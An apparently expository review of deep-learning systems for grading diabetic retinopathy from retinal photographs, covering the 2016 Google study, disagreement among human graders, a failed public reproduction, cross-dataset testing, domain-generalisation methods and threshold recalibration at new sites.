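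Some developers now train on Messidor-2, so it is no longer an external test of their networks. El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, trained on a mixture of APTOS, Messidor-2 and part of EyePACS, so their QWK of 0.94 is weak evidence of how well their network would grade photographs from new hospitals.

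Nobody outside the developer can check whether a general-purpose AI model was trained on the Messidor-2 photographs or their grades. Hunt and colleagues gave the photographs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI with no special training in this task, and measured an AUC of 0.83 against the Iowa labels. They treat this as an upper bound because the photographs and several sets of grades are on the public internet and may have been in the model's training data.

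Developers can also use a dataset without training on it directly. Krause and colleagues used Messidor-2, among other photographs, to choose their network's design and settings, then tested the finished network on photographs from EyePACS clinics instead.

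## The 2016 Google study, its graders and its reproduction

Krause's team at Google used Messidor-2 to refine the system that Gulshan and colleagues had described in *JAMA* in 2016. The team also found that specialists working alone missed 18% to 26% of the eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy. Voets and colleagues then rebuilt the 2016 network with public photographs and got AUCs well below Google's 0.99.

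### How the Google team built the system

Google Research announced the study in *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, presenting the system as a way to help doctors in places with few specialists. Gulshan and colleagues collected 128,175 photographs centred on the macula from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals. They deliberately included extra abnormal eyes, so 28.1% of the photographs with complete grades were referable.

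Google paid 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade the photographs. Each photograph received three to seven grades. One grader read 20 photographs and another read 62,508. "Referable" meant moderate or worse retinopathy, or an exudate within one disc diameter of the macula.

The network, Inception-v3, had 22 million adjustable weights, which were first set by training on everyday photographs. The team shrank each retinal photograph so that the retina was 299 pixels across. The network gave each photograph four scores, for moderate or worse retinopathy, severe or worse retinopathy, referable macular oedema, and whether the photograph was fully gradable. The researchers used 80% of the retinal photographs to set the weights and the other 20%, the tuning set, for decisions such as when to stop training. They trained ten networks and averaged their scores.

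### Two thresholds on two test sets

Google tested its network on EyePACS-1, a random sample of retinal photographs of 4,997 people from American screening sites. The sites widened the pupils for about 40% of the pictures. Eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and their majority vote decided whether it was referable. Google also tested the network on Messidor-2, comparing its results with the majority vote of seven ophthalmologists.

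Gulshan and colleagues chose two operating thresholds on the development photographs before testing. One aimed to match the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and the other aimed for a sensitivity of 97%, since a screening tool should miss few cases.

| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.991 (0.988–0.993) | 0.990 (0.986–0.995) |
| High-specificity threshold: sensitivity | 90.3% | 87.0% |
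| High-specificity threshold: specificity | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| High-sensitivity threshold: sensitivity | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| High-sensitivity threshold: specificity | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both thresholds came close to their targets on both test sets. Of the 8,788 fully gradable photographs in EyePACS-1, 683 were referable. At the high-specificity threshold, the network missed 66 of them and wrongly flagged 150 others. At the high-sensitivity threshold, it missed about 17 and wrongly flagged about 535, so the share of positive results that were correct fell from 80% to about 55%.

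These figures exclude the photographs that were not fully gradable, including 1,158 in EyePACS-1. When the researchers included them and counted them as cases to refer, the AUC fell to 0.974 and specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The lower specificity is closer to what a clinic with similar photographs could expect.

The network was also worse at recognising advanced disease as advanced. Its sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 84.0% on EyePACS-1 at the high-specificity threshold. Some of the eyes it missed on this measure may still have been flagged for referral because their scores for moderate disease were high enough.

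### How many photographs, and how many grades?

To find out how much data the network needed, Gulshan and colleagues retrained it on random samples of between 208 and 103,698 photographs. They measured specificity at 97% sensitivity on the tuning set. Performance stopped improving at about 60,000 photographs, of which about 17,000 were referable.

They then varied the number of grades per photograph. Using more grades on the training photographs did not improve the network. On the tuning photographs, however, using one grade each instead of an average of 4.5 cut the measured specificity by 36%, even though the network was the same.

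A few wrong labels in a test set can greatly lower a network's measured specificity. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs labelled referable and 900 labelled healthy, and a network ranks every truly diseased eye above every healthy one. To reach 97% sensitivity, it must flag 97 of the 100 "referable" eyes. If five of those 100 are really healthy, it must flag the 95 diseased eyes and two of the mislabelled ones. Nothing distinguishes the mislabelled eyes from the other healthy eyes, so on average the network must also flag about a third of the 900, which lowers its measured specificity to about 67%.

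Gulshan and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend their grading budget on the photographs they use for evaluation. Voets and colleagues were less sure that the experiment isolated the effect of the grades, and thought overfitting (learning quirks of the training photographs) could account for part of the drop.

### How often ophthalmologists agree

In the 2016 study, two ophthalmologists gave the same yes-or-no answer on referral 95.9% of the time in EyePACS-1. More than nine in ten of those photographs were not referable, and graders agree easily on healthy eyes, which raised the overall rate. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the referable photographs, compared with 85.6% of the others.

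Agreement was much lower on the five-grade scale. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used mostly the same development photographs and found that two ophthalmologists gave the same grade 55.4% of the time. An ophthalmologist who regraded a photograph later repeated the original grade 70.7% of the time.

### What specialists miss when they work alone

Krause and colleagues measured graders against a stricter standard, the adjudicated grades of three retina specialists on a new set of 1,958 photographs from EyePACS clinics. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same set without discussion. Of the 1,813 gradable photographs, 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy by the adjudicated grades. The table gives QWK over all five grades, and sensitivity and specificity for moderate or worse retinopathy. The specialists' figures come from the grades they gave before discussion.

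| Grader | QWK | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 0.82 | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 0.80 | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 0.91 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.91 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 0.84 | 75.2% | 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 0.80 | 74.9% | 97.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 0.82 | 76.4% | 97.5% |
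| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| New Google network | 0.84 | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The retina specialists had an advantage because each had helped set the adjudicated grades. Even so, two of the three did no better than the general ophthalmologists. A majority vote of the specialists missed 25 of the 210 eyes, and in 22 of those the vote was "no retinopathy".

A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade and recorded the likely reason for each difference.

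| Reason for the difference | Photographs | Ophthalmologists too low | Ophthalmologists too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Most missed microaneurysms don't affect referral, but mistaking a haemorrhage for a microaneurysm often does. About a third of the disagreements changed the referral decision.

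Dust and lens marks that look like microaneurysms caused the same error across many photographs. The specialists also disagreed about the boundaries between grades, for example when a photograph showed many haemorrhages but not all four quadrants. For macular oedema, some had counted exudates up to two disc diameters from the centre instead of one, so Krause and colleagues left the specialists' individual oedema grades out of the analysis.

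Adjudication can also miss errors. The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so any haemorrhage that all three overlooked remained undetected.

### Sharper images and a small adjudicated set

Krause and colleagues also rebuilt the network. They trained it on about 1.67 million photographs, most of which had only the routine grades from EyePACS, and had it predict those grades separately from the ophthalmologists' grades. They used the adjudicated grades of 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the total, to choose the design and settings. They enlarged the input from 299 to 779 pixels across. A microaneurysm that covers one pixel or less at 299 pixels across covers about seven at 779.

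The table gives the AUC for moderate or worse retinopathy on the new test photographs.

| Reference standard | 2016 design, 299 pixels | 2016 design, 779 pixels | Full new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Increasing the image size to about 450 pixels gave most of the benefit of larger images. For mild or worse retinopathy, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades but barely changed it against the majority vote. This is probably because the majority vote had classed 58 of the 125 eyes with mild retinopathy as healthy, so a network that could detect the microaneurysms in those eyes would be marked wrong for flagging them.

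Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a substantial improvement. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that set, because the full system also had far more training photographs, a newer network design and a five-grade output. Guan and colleagues tested the change of output alone and found that training on all five grades, rather than on a yes-or-no label, raised the AUC for referable retinopathy from 0.956 to 0.971.

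### The reproduction with public photographs

Google did not publish its code or most of its photographs. Voets and colleagues therefore wrote their own version of the algorithm and trained it on the Kaggle release of EyePACS photographs.

| | Google, 2016 | Voets and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning photographs | 118,419 | 57,146 |
| Source | EyePACS and three Indian hospitals | Kaggle release only |
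| Grades per photograph | 3 to 7 | 1 |
| Network and image size | Inception-v3, 299 pixels | Inception-v3, 299 pixels |
| Predictions | Four, including macular oedema | Moderate or worse retinopathy |
| Test photographs from EyePACS | EyePACS-1 | 8,790 from the Kaggle release |
| Labels for Messidor-2 | Per photograph, by vote | Per patient, Iowa consensus |

The reproduction team matched the share of referable eyes in Google's datasets and, like Google, averaged ten networks. The AUC was 0.951 on the Kaggle photographs and 0.853 on Messidor-2. At the high-sensitivity threshold, the ensemble detected 90.6% of referable Kaggle photographs with a specificity of 84.7%. On Messidor-2, its sensitivity was 81.8% and its specificity 71.2%, compared with 96.1% and 93.9% for Google's ensemble.

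### Why the reproduction fell short

Voets and colleagues did not think their result overturned the 2016 findings, since other groups had also built accurate systems. They considered several explanations.

The number of photographs is probably a minor factor. The reproduction team had about 45,700 for setting the weights, and they read Google's experiment as showing that performance levels off at around 40,000, though Google put the plateau at 60,000.

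**Undisclosed details.** These mattered a great deal. Before training, a programmer rescales the brightness values of every picture, and the 2016 paper did not specify how. In their 2018 preprint, Voets and colleagues tried three common methods:

| Rescaling method | AUC on Kaggle | AUC on Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from −1 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
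| Range from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

One unreported choice therefore changed the AUC by up to 0.08. The scores rose again in the 2019 version, and Voets and colleagues attribute the increase to settings that Google had published in the meantime.

In private correspondence, the Google researchers suggested that a network trained only on the Kaggle photographs had adapted too closely to the cameras and patients in that dataset. In their past experiments, this problem had lowered AUC by up to 10 points. It could help explain why the gap was so much wider on the French photographs.

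The Google researchers also pointed to the single grades on the Kaggle test photographs and the per-patient labels on Messidor-2. Judging by the adjudicated grades, copying each patient's label to both eyes, as Rakhlin also did, mislabels about 56 of the 380 "referable" photographs. A network that ranked every eye perfectly would rank those 56 with the non-referable eyes and score an AUC of about 0.93, which would account for roughly half of the gap on Messidor-2.

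Google's later work supports this explanation for the EyePACS photographs too. Krause and colleagues retrained the 2016 design on the 2016 photographs and got an AUC of 0.942 against adjudicated grades, which makes the Kaggle result of 0.951 look less disappointing. The two tests used different photographs and different kinds of labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

**Mistakes.** Voets and colleagues also acknowledged that either team might have made an error.

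Their study cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the gap, because the photographs, the grades and some of the settings all changed at once. The small image size cannot explain the gap, because it was the same in both studies. Only Google could separate the causes further, by running its original network on the Kaggle test photographs or by training the new code on its own photographs with one grade each.

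### Later work on label quality

Wrong labels have different effects in training and in testing. In training, a network can partly average them out. Guan and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits with known labels. Changing half of the training labels at random raised the error rate only from 1.0% to 2.3%, and with 80% of them wrong it was 8.2%.

Graders' mistakes on retinas are not random, however, because ophthalmologists tend to overlook the same faint microaneurysms and misread the same lens marks. A network can learn these mistakes. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) found similar causes behind the labels that were hardest to correct. Small lesions and poor pictures made diseased eyes look healthy, while water spots, reflections and lens stains made healthy eyes look diseased.

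Better training labels can help. Ju's team had ophthalmologists regrade the Kaggle photographs, and *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that training on majority votes instead of the original grades raised all three reported scores by 2 to 16 percentage points. This is a bigger gain than Google found in 2016 from adding grades to its training set, but Ju's team was distinguishing all the stages of retinopathy, not making a single referral decision.

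Guan and colleagues used existing grades to train a network that predicted the opinion of each of 30 ophthalmologists, with one more output for all the others, and then combined the predictions using weights. On 3,547 adjudicated photographs, this cut the share of wrong grades from 23.8% to 20.6%. The method requires several graders with known identities, which the Kaggle release doesn't have.

Methods that try to compensate for bad labels have done less well. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared ten such methods with ordinary training. One of its datasets, DRTiD, has 3,100 photographs with both community health workers' grades and an expert consensus. Only one method beat ordinary training there, and only on accuracy averaged over the last rounds of training. Two methods narrowly beat it on the regraded Kaggle photographs.

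Some of these methods treat a photograph as mislabelled if the network keeps getting it wrong. Photographs of severe and proliferative retinopathy are rare, so the network gets them wrong early in training and these methods discard them. On DRTiD, one such method failed completely on both grades.

Practice has improved unevenly. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a 2025 study of widefield images from 50 eyes, a senior specialist settled disagreements between two trainee retina specialists at weekly meetings. After eight meetings, the study reports a kappa of 0.91 for the trainees' ICDR grades.

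Many evaluations still use less rigorous grading. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 datasets used to test commercial eye software. Only 25% had three or more graders, 26% had two, 17% had one, and the rest didn't specify. In 2026, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested a system in Italy against one experienced ophthalmologist. If that ophthalmologist missed as many cases as the ophthalmologists in Krause's study, many correct alarms would count as false. The 2026 study from Liberia used two optometrists, and a retina specialist reviewed only their disagreements, so a lesion that both optometrists missed never reached the specialist.

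### Does the system match specialists?

Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, describe the 2016 network's performance as comparable to or better than that of expert ophthalmologists. Those experts were the eight who graded EyePACS-1 and the seven who graded Messidor-2. Google invited them because they were its most self-consistent board-certified graders, so they were probably better than average.

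The reference standard was the majority vote of the same ophthalmologists who were compared with the network. This favoured each ophthalmologist, whose own grade counted towards the vote. It also favoured the network, which had trained on grades from the group that the test graders came from. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged the second problem and called for a test against experts who had not helped to develop the system. The 2016 study showed that the network agreed with the panel's majority about as well as individual panel members did.

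Krause and colleagues used a better standard and described their new network as "on par" with individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. Its QWK of 0.84 is within their range, but it made different errors. At its chosen threshold, it missed 6 of the 210 eyes with moderate or worse disease and wrongly flagged 123 others. The majority vote of the three retina specialists missed 25 and wrongly flagged 10. A screening programme might prefer the network's errors if it can handle the extra referrals.

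Deep learning compares more favourably with routine graders. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a 2019 test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, used the adjudicated grades of an international panel of retina specialists as its reference standard. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 97% for the network and 74% for the programme's human graders, with specificities of 96% and 98%. The result is easier to interpret because the programme's graders had not set the standard.

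All of these comparisons cover only the reading of photographs. The graders in the two Google studies judged single photographs on a screen, without examining the patient or seeing results from a letter chart or retinal scan.

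## Training on some datasets and testing on others

Google's 2016 network kept its accuracy on Messidor-2, a dataset it had not been trained on. One such result is weak evidence that a network will do well on other datasets, so researchers now train a network on several public datasets, test it on one they left out, and repeat with a different dataset left out.

### The leave-one-dataset-out protocol

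Four datasets appear in these tests alongside EyePACS, APTOS 2019 and Messidor-2:

- DDR has 12,522 graded photographs from 147 hospitals in China.
- IDRiD has 516 photographs from India, and specialists have outlined the lesions in 81 of them.
- DeepDRiD comes from a contest in grading retinopathy and judging image quality. One recent test used 400 of its photographs.
- FGADR has about 1,800 photographs with outlined lesions, and nearly all of them show diseased eyes.

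*Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains* (Che, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a public benchmark called GDRBench. In its main test, each of six datasets takes a turn as the target. Researchers train a network on the other five and score its grading of the target, then average the scores from the six rounds. They must not train the network on any photograph or grade from the target dataset, and they should not use the target to decide when to stop training or which version of the network to keep.

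GDRBench also has a harder test, in which the network trains on only one dataset and is tested on the others plus EyePACS and DDR, about 100,000 photographs in all.

Che and colleagues first tried ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training photographs. Across the six rounds of the main test, the mean AUC for the five-grade task was 0.759, ranging from 0.662 on FGADR to 0.823 on IDRiD. The network assigned the correct grade to 44% of photographs. When the network was trained on a single dataset, the mean AUC was 0.671.

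A network trained only on FGADR correctly graded just 5.6% of the photographs in the other datasets. FGADR contains hardly any healthy eyes, so the network probably graded almost every eye as diseased, while most of the eyes in EyePACS, one of the other datasets, are healthy.

### How far the scores fall

In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a grading system within each of three datasets: EyePACS, DDR and APTOS. They also trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. The table shows their results alongside others from 2026. The same-dataset score for their system is the mean of its scores on the three datasets.

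| System | Training data | Same-dataset QWK | Left-out QWK | Range of left-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulman and colleagues | Two of three datasets | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.524 (EyePACS) to 0.863 (APTOS) |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training | Five of six datasets | not reported | 0.710 | 0.462 (FGADR) to 0.795 (APTOS) |
| Zhang and colleagues, lesion-based system | Five of six datasets | not reported | 0.761 | 0.551 (FGADR) to 0.849 (Messidor-2) |
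| Boumeshed and colleagues | APTOS only | 0.882 | 0.410 | 0.327 to 0.455 (Messidor-2, four training runs) |

In Sulman's tests, the drop in QWK from leaving a dataset out of training depended on the dataset. QWK fell from 0.914 to 0.863 on APTOS, from 0.935 to 0.787 on DDR, and from 0.761 to 0.524 on EyePACS. Some of the EyePACS drop comes from having less training data, because leaving it out removes two thirds of the training photographs. The scores with each dataset included in training may also be slightly high, because Sulman and colleagues, who balanced their splits by dataset and grade, do not mention keeping a patient's two eyes in the same split.

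Scores on a new dataset are also much less stable. When Boumeshed's team trained the same network four times from different random starting points, the standard deviation of QWK was 0.009 on APTOS and 0.057 on Messidor-2. Sensitivity for referable DR on Messidor-2 ranged from 16% to 35% between runs, so a paper that reports one run could give either figure.

Small changes in image processing had similarly large effects. Skipping a contrast-enhancement step on the Messidor-2 photographs lowered QWK from 0.455 to 0.326. Swapping the red and blue channels did more damage. On APTOS, QWK dropped to 0.700 from 0.873, and on Messidor-2 it dropped to 0.074, close to chance.

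Training on more datasets seems to help a great deal. Zhang's ordinary network, trained on five datasets, scored 0.783 on Messidor-2, nearly twice the average of Boumeshed's four APTOS-trained networks. The comparison is rough because Zhang's network was also larger and used photographs 1,024 pixels across instead of 224.

### Held-out photographs and external photographs

Internal validation can overstate a network's performance even when the photographs come from several datasets. Uddin and colleagues pooled six datasets, held out part of each and reported a QWK of 0.804 on the 58,689 held-out photographs. They describe the evaluation as "held-out rather than external" because the training and test photographs share their sources.

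The next table compares their scores on individual datasets with those of Zhang's lesion-based system, which was not trained on any photographs from the dataset it was tested on.

| Dataset | Uddin and colleagues, dataset in training | Zhang and colleagues, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 0.925 | 0.846 |
| DDR | 0.878 | 0.777 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| IDRiD | 0.830 | 0.785 |
| FGADR | 0.810 | 0.551 |

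The networks and the test photographs differ, so small gaps mean little, but the gap on FGADR is too large to dismiss. A network that trains on part of FGADR can learn how its graders apply the scale, which helps on the rest of FGADR but not in a clinic. FGADR's annotators also outlined lesions differently from those who worked on other datasets. Zhang's team found that the typical outlined microaneurysm covers 78 square pixels in FGADR, 21 in IDRiD and 12 in DDR.

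A result called "cross-dataset" can come from testing a model on the same datasets it was trained on. El Bellaj and colleagues used the term for a QWK of 0.94, which they measured on the same mixture of datasets they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the design from its published description and tested it on each dataset in turn, leaving that dataset out of training. The mean QWK was 0.723, with 0.449 on FGADR and 0.841 on APTOS. Some of the difference may come from the rebuilding, since El Bellaj and colleagues had not released their code.

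Sulman and colleagues also trained a system on EyePACS, DDR and APTOS together and tested it on two other datasets, where it had a QWK of 0.764 on IDRiD and 0.825 on DeepDRiD. It gave the exact grade to only 62% of the IDRiD photographs and 69% of the DeepDRiD photographs. For referable DR, however, its sensitivity was 93% on IDRiD and 98% on DeepDRiD, with specificities of 84% and 82%. A clinic that only needs a referral decision could find the system useful even though its five-grade accuracy is poor.

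### Which grades fail most

Mild disease is the hardest grade to recognise in an unfamiliar dataset. The table gives the share of eyes at each grade that Boumeshed's main network graded correctly.

| ICDR grade | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 53% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 19% |
| 3 | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 39% | 54% |

The network recognised 4 of the 270 eyes with mild disease in Messidor-2. It graded 86% of all the photographs as healthy, although only 58% were. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, two of three APTOS-trained systems detected none of these 270 eyes, and the third detected about 15%.

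Microaneurysms, the only lesions in an eye with mild retinopathy, are easily lost when a camera or a processing step changes the sharpness of the image. Zhang's team did not use grade 1 photographs to teach its system what lesions look like, because the system's feature maps might be too coarse to show microaneurysms.

The networks also grade severe disease poorly, even on datasets they were trained on. On test photographs from their three training datasets, two versions of Sulman's system correctly graded only 27–30% of mild eyes (grade 1) and 37–39% of severe eyes (grade 3). They often graded mild eyes as healthy and severe eyes as moderate. If a clinic refers patients from grade 2, neither error changes the referral. Uddin's system missed 950 eyes with severe or proliferative disease but graded 819 of them as moderate, so those patients would still see a specialist, though perhaps too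 late.

The more dangerous failure in Boumeshed's test was missing grade 2 (moderate) disease. The network missed 297 of the 457 referable eyes in Messidor-2. Only 110 of the referable eyes had severe or proliferative disease, so at least 187 of the missed eyes had moderate disease.

### What the remedies do and how much they gain

Domain generalisation is the attempt to make a network work on datasets it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested many methods for this on the same six datasets, averaging three training runs for each.

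| Method | What it changes | Mean left-out QWK | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.710 | – |
| MixStyle | Mixes the look of different photographs | 0.720 | +0.010 |
| GDRNet | Alters photographs and the training goal | 0.715 | +0.005 |
| AdvBlur | Trains on blurred photographs | 0.708 | −0.002 |
| SWAD | Seeks flat minima | 0.715 | +0.005 |
| SAGM | Seeks flat minima | 0.721 | +0.011 |
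| VREx | Evens out the errors between datasets | 0.725 | +0.015 |
| Lesion-based system | Grades from lesion scores alone | 0.761 | +0.051 |

Most of the gains are close in size to the variation between runs. The standard deviation of the mean QWK was 0.006 for the ordinary network and 0.016 for one with a different design.

Cameras differ in colour, brightness and sharpness, and none of these should affect the grade. MixStyle aims to make a network less sensitive to them by changing the numbers it calculates in its early layers. The average and spread of these numbers mostly reflect the overall look of a photograph. Suppose they are 4 and 2 in one photograph and 8 and 1 in another. MixStyle can give the first photograph an average of 6 and a spread of 1.5, halfway between the two. A lesion that produced the value 8, two spreads above average, now produces 9, still two spreads above average.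 The lesion stands out as much as before, but the photograph's overall look has changed as if it came from another camera.

GDRNet, Che and colleagues' own method, varies the colour, brightness and sharpness of the training photographs and adds halos, holes, spots and blur. It also trains the network to recognise two altered versions of a photograph as the same picture, and gives more weight to rare combinations of grade and dataset. In the 2023 benchmark, the full method raised the mean AUC from 0.759 to 0.826. Varying colour, brightness and sharpness alone raised it to 0.793.

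GDRNet's gain nearly disappeared in Zhang's comparison, which used QWK, a newer network and larger photographs. A stronger ordinary network may already handle some of the changes that GDRNet's alterations prepare a network for.

*AdvBlur* (2025) describes training on blurred photographs and reports better results than an earlier leading method that used information beyond the photographs. Zhang's team rebuilt AdvBlur without access to its code. Their version scored no better than a network trained in the ordinary way, and its QWK fell slightly more when the test photographs were blurred (0.063 against 0.053).

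Sulman and colleagues added a second network that predicts which dataset a photograph came from, and trained the grader to make that prediction fail. If the grader's internal features contain no information about the dataset, it cannot rely on that dataset's quirks. However, this did not improve grading on the left-out datasets. On EyePACS, the grader's QWK was 0.524 with this component and 0.543 without it, and making the component stronger did not help. One possible reason is that the datasets differ in disease as well as appearance. Half the eyes in APTOS are healthy, compared with almost three quarters in EyePACS, so removing information about the dataset may also remove some evidence of disease.

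Training searches for weights that give a low error. Such a solution is called a flat minimum if small changes in the weights barely increase the error, and a sharp minimum if they greatly increase it. A model at a flat minimum may also tolerate small changes in the photographs. SWAD averages the weights from many points late in training, which tends to find a flat minimum. SAGM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low error.

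VREx adds a penalty when a network does much better on some training datasets than on others. Suppose one solution has errors of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 on three datasets, and another has 0.32 on each. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it favors the first solution, whose average is 0.30. With a large enough penalty, VREx favors the second, which seems less likely to depend on features peculiar to one or two datasets.

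**Grading from lesions.** Zhang's system had the largest gain. It starts with severity grades alone and needs no outlined lesions:

1. The system learns typical patterns from healthy photographs, and a separate set of patterns from diseased photographs that look unlike anything in the healthy ones.
2. For each new photograph, it measures how strongly each of 14 lesion patterns appears anywhere in the retina.
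3. It multiplies the 14 measurements by positive weights, adds them up and compares the total with four thresholds to choose a grade.

The model grades each photograph using only its lesion scores, and this restriction seems to be essential. When the team replaced the simple sum with a more flexible calculation from the same 14 scores, mean QWK fell from 0.761 to 0.715. Other groups have supplied lesion information as an extra input, with little success. Boumeshed's team added lesion counts and areas to its network and found no reliable improvement. Uddin's grader received lesion maps, but removing them or replacing them with another patient's changed QWK by no more than 0.0003. A network that can grade from the whole photograph does not need the maps.

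The lesion-based system helps mainly by avoiding large errors. Its exact-grade accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training. On DDR, it had a higher QWK than the ordinary network but lower exact-grade accuracy.

A network can also learn patterns that are not lesions. Zhang's team added an artificial mark to the training photographs so that it tended to appear with disease, then reversed the relationship in the test photographs. When the mark was in a corner outside the retina, the ordinary network's QWK on APTOS fell by 0.192, while the lesion-based system's did not change because it does not use that area. When the mark was inside the retina, the lesion-based system's QWK fell by 0.262, more than the ordinary network's drop of 0.179.

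### How a system can keep its AUC and still fail

A new camera can shift a network's scores without changing its AUC, so the right threshold at one site may be wrong at another.

For example, suppose a network's scores form a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy eyes and another centred on 2.5 for diseased eyes, each with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.96. The developer sets the threshold at 1.25, halfway between the two centres. At one new clinic, a different camera lowers every score by 1, and at a second clinic, a different camera raises every score by 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 people at each site, 100 of whom have the disease.

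| | Original site | Scores 1 lower | Scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Diseased, flagged | 89 | 60 | 99 |
| Diseased, missed | 11 | 40 | 1 |
| Healthy, flagged | 95 | 11 | 361 |
| Correct decisions | 89% | 95% | 64% |

With lower scores, the network misses almost four times as many patients, yet its accuracy rises because it raises fewer false alarms among the many healthy people. With higher scores, it misses almost nobody but refers 361 healthy people to a specialist. The clinics could restore the original performance by moving the threshold to 0.25 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

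Boumeshed's network was worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes on Messidor-2 than on APTOS, and it also needed a different threshold. The best threshold for the combined probability of grades 2 to 4 was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. The network still gave many diseased eyes in the French dataset higher scores than healthy ones, but scores were generally much lower. Choosing a new threshold from part of Messidor-2 and testing it on the rest raised sensitivity from 35.0% to 67.6%, while specificity fell from 96.6% to 77.7%. At these rates, the network would catch about 309 of the 457 referable eyes instead of 160, and would wrongly flag about 287 others instead of 44.

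AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795, and changing the threshold could not reverse this because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Refitting the cutoffs for all five grades raised QWK from 0.455 to 0.583, recovering about a third of the loss. Sheng and colleagues, whom Boumeshed's team cites, trained a more complex network on APTOS, set its thresholds on APTOS alone, and tested it on Messidor-2. Its QWK fell from 0.896 to 0.642.

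### Adjusting a system with local photographs

Sulman and colleagues measured how much performance a site could recover with 200 of its own graded photographs. A network normally outputs a probability for each grade and chooses the most likely one. They instead calculated the expected grade, the sum of each grade times its probability, and fitted four cutoffs to convert it to a final grade. If an eye's probabilities for grades 0 to 4 are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the usual rule gives grade 0. The expected grade is 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 1.07, which a site would count as moderate disease if its cutoff between grades 1 and 2 were below 1.07.

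On EyePACS, which had supplied no training photographs, this adjustment raised QWK from 0.524 to 0.597 for the full system and from 0.533 to 0.621 for a version that learned about image quality without human ratings, but only from 0.547 to 0.565 for an ordinary network. The same adjustment raised QWK by only 0.011 for a system that had trained on EyePACS. Most of the improvement on the left-out dataset therefore came from correcting for the change of site, perhaps because the EyePACS clinicians drew the lines between grades in different places.

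Two hundred photographs may be too few for a screening programme to choose a referral threshold with any confidence. If 5% of eyes are referable, the sample contains about ten such eyes, and missing one of them lowers the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points. A site would need to add more diseased eyes to the sample.

A different adjustment, temperature scaling, corrects a network whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A probability of 99% might become 90%, but it can never cross 50%, so the method cannot correct a shift that has pushed the probabilities for diseased eyes below 50%.

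In the benchmark of frozen foundation models, researchers fitted temperature scaling on APTOS and measured the average gap between each system's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on APTOS and 8.6 to 14.9 on the French photographs of Messidor-2, where scaling had almost no effect.

A model's confidence can still help if it is lower for difficult photographs. When Sulman's team sent a human the 20% of test photographs that the model graded least confidently, accuracy rose from 86.5% on the full test set to 92.3% on the rest. The test photographs came from the same datasets as the training photographs, and the team warns that each site must set its own confidence cutoff for sending photographs to a human.

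### Retinal foundation models

A foundation model learns general features from a very large dataset before it is adapted to a specific task. RETFound, the best-known one for the retina, was trained to fill in hidden patches in about 1.6 million ungraded retinal images. If it learned general features of retinas this way, a grader built on it might depend less on any one dataset.

*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* kept the weights of three pretrained networks fixed, trained a small classifier on top of each using APTOS photographs, and tested the classifiers on Messidor-2.

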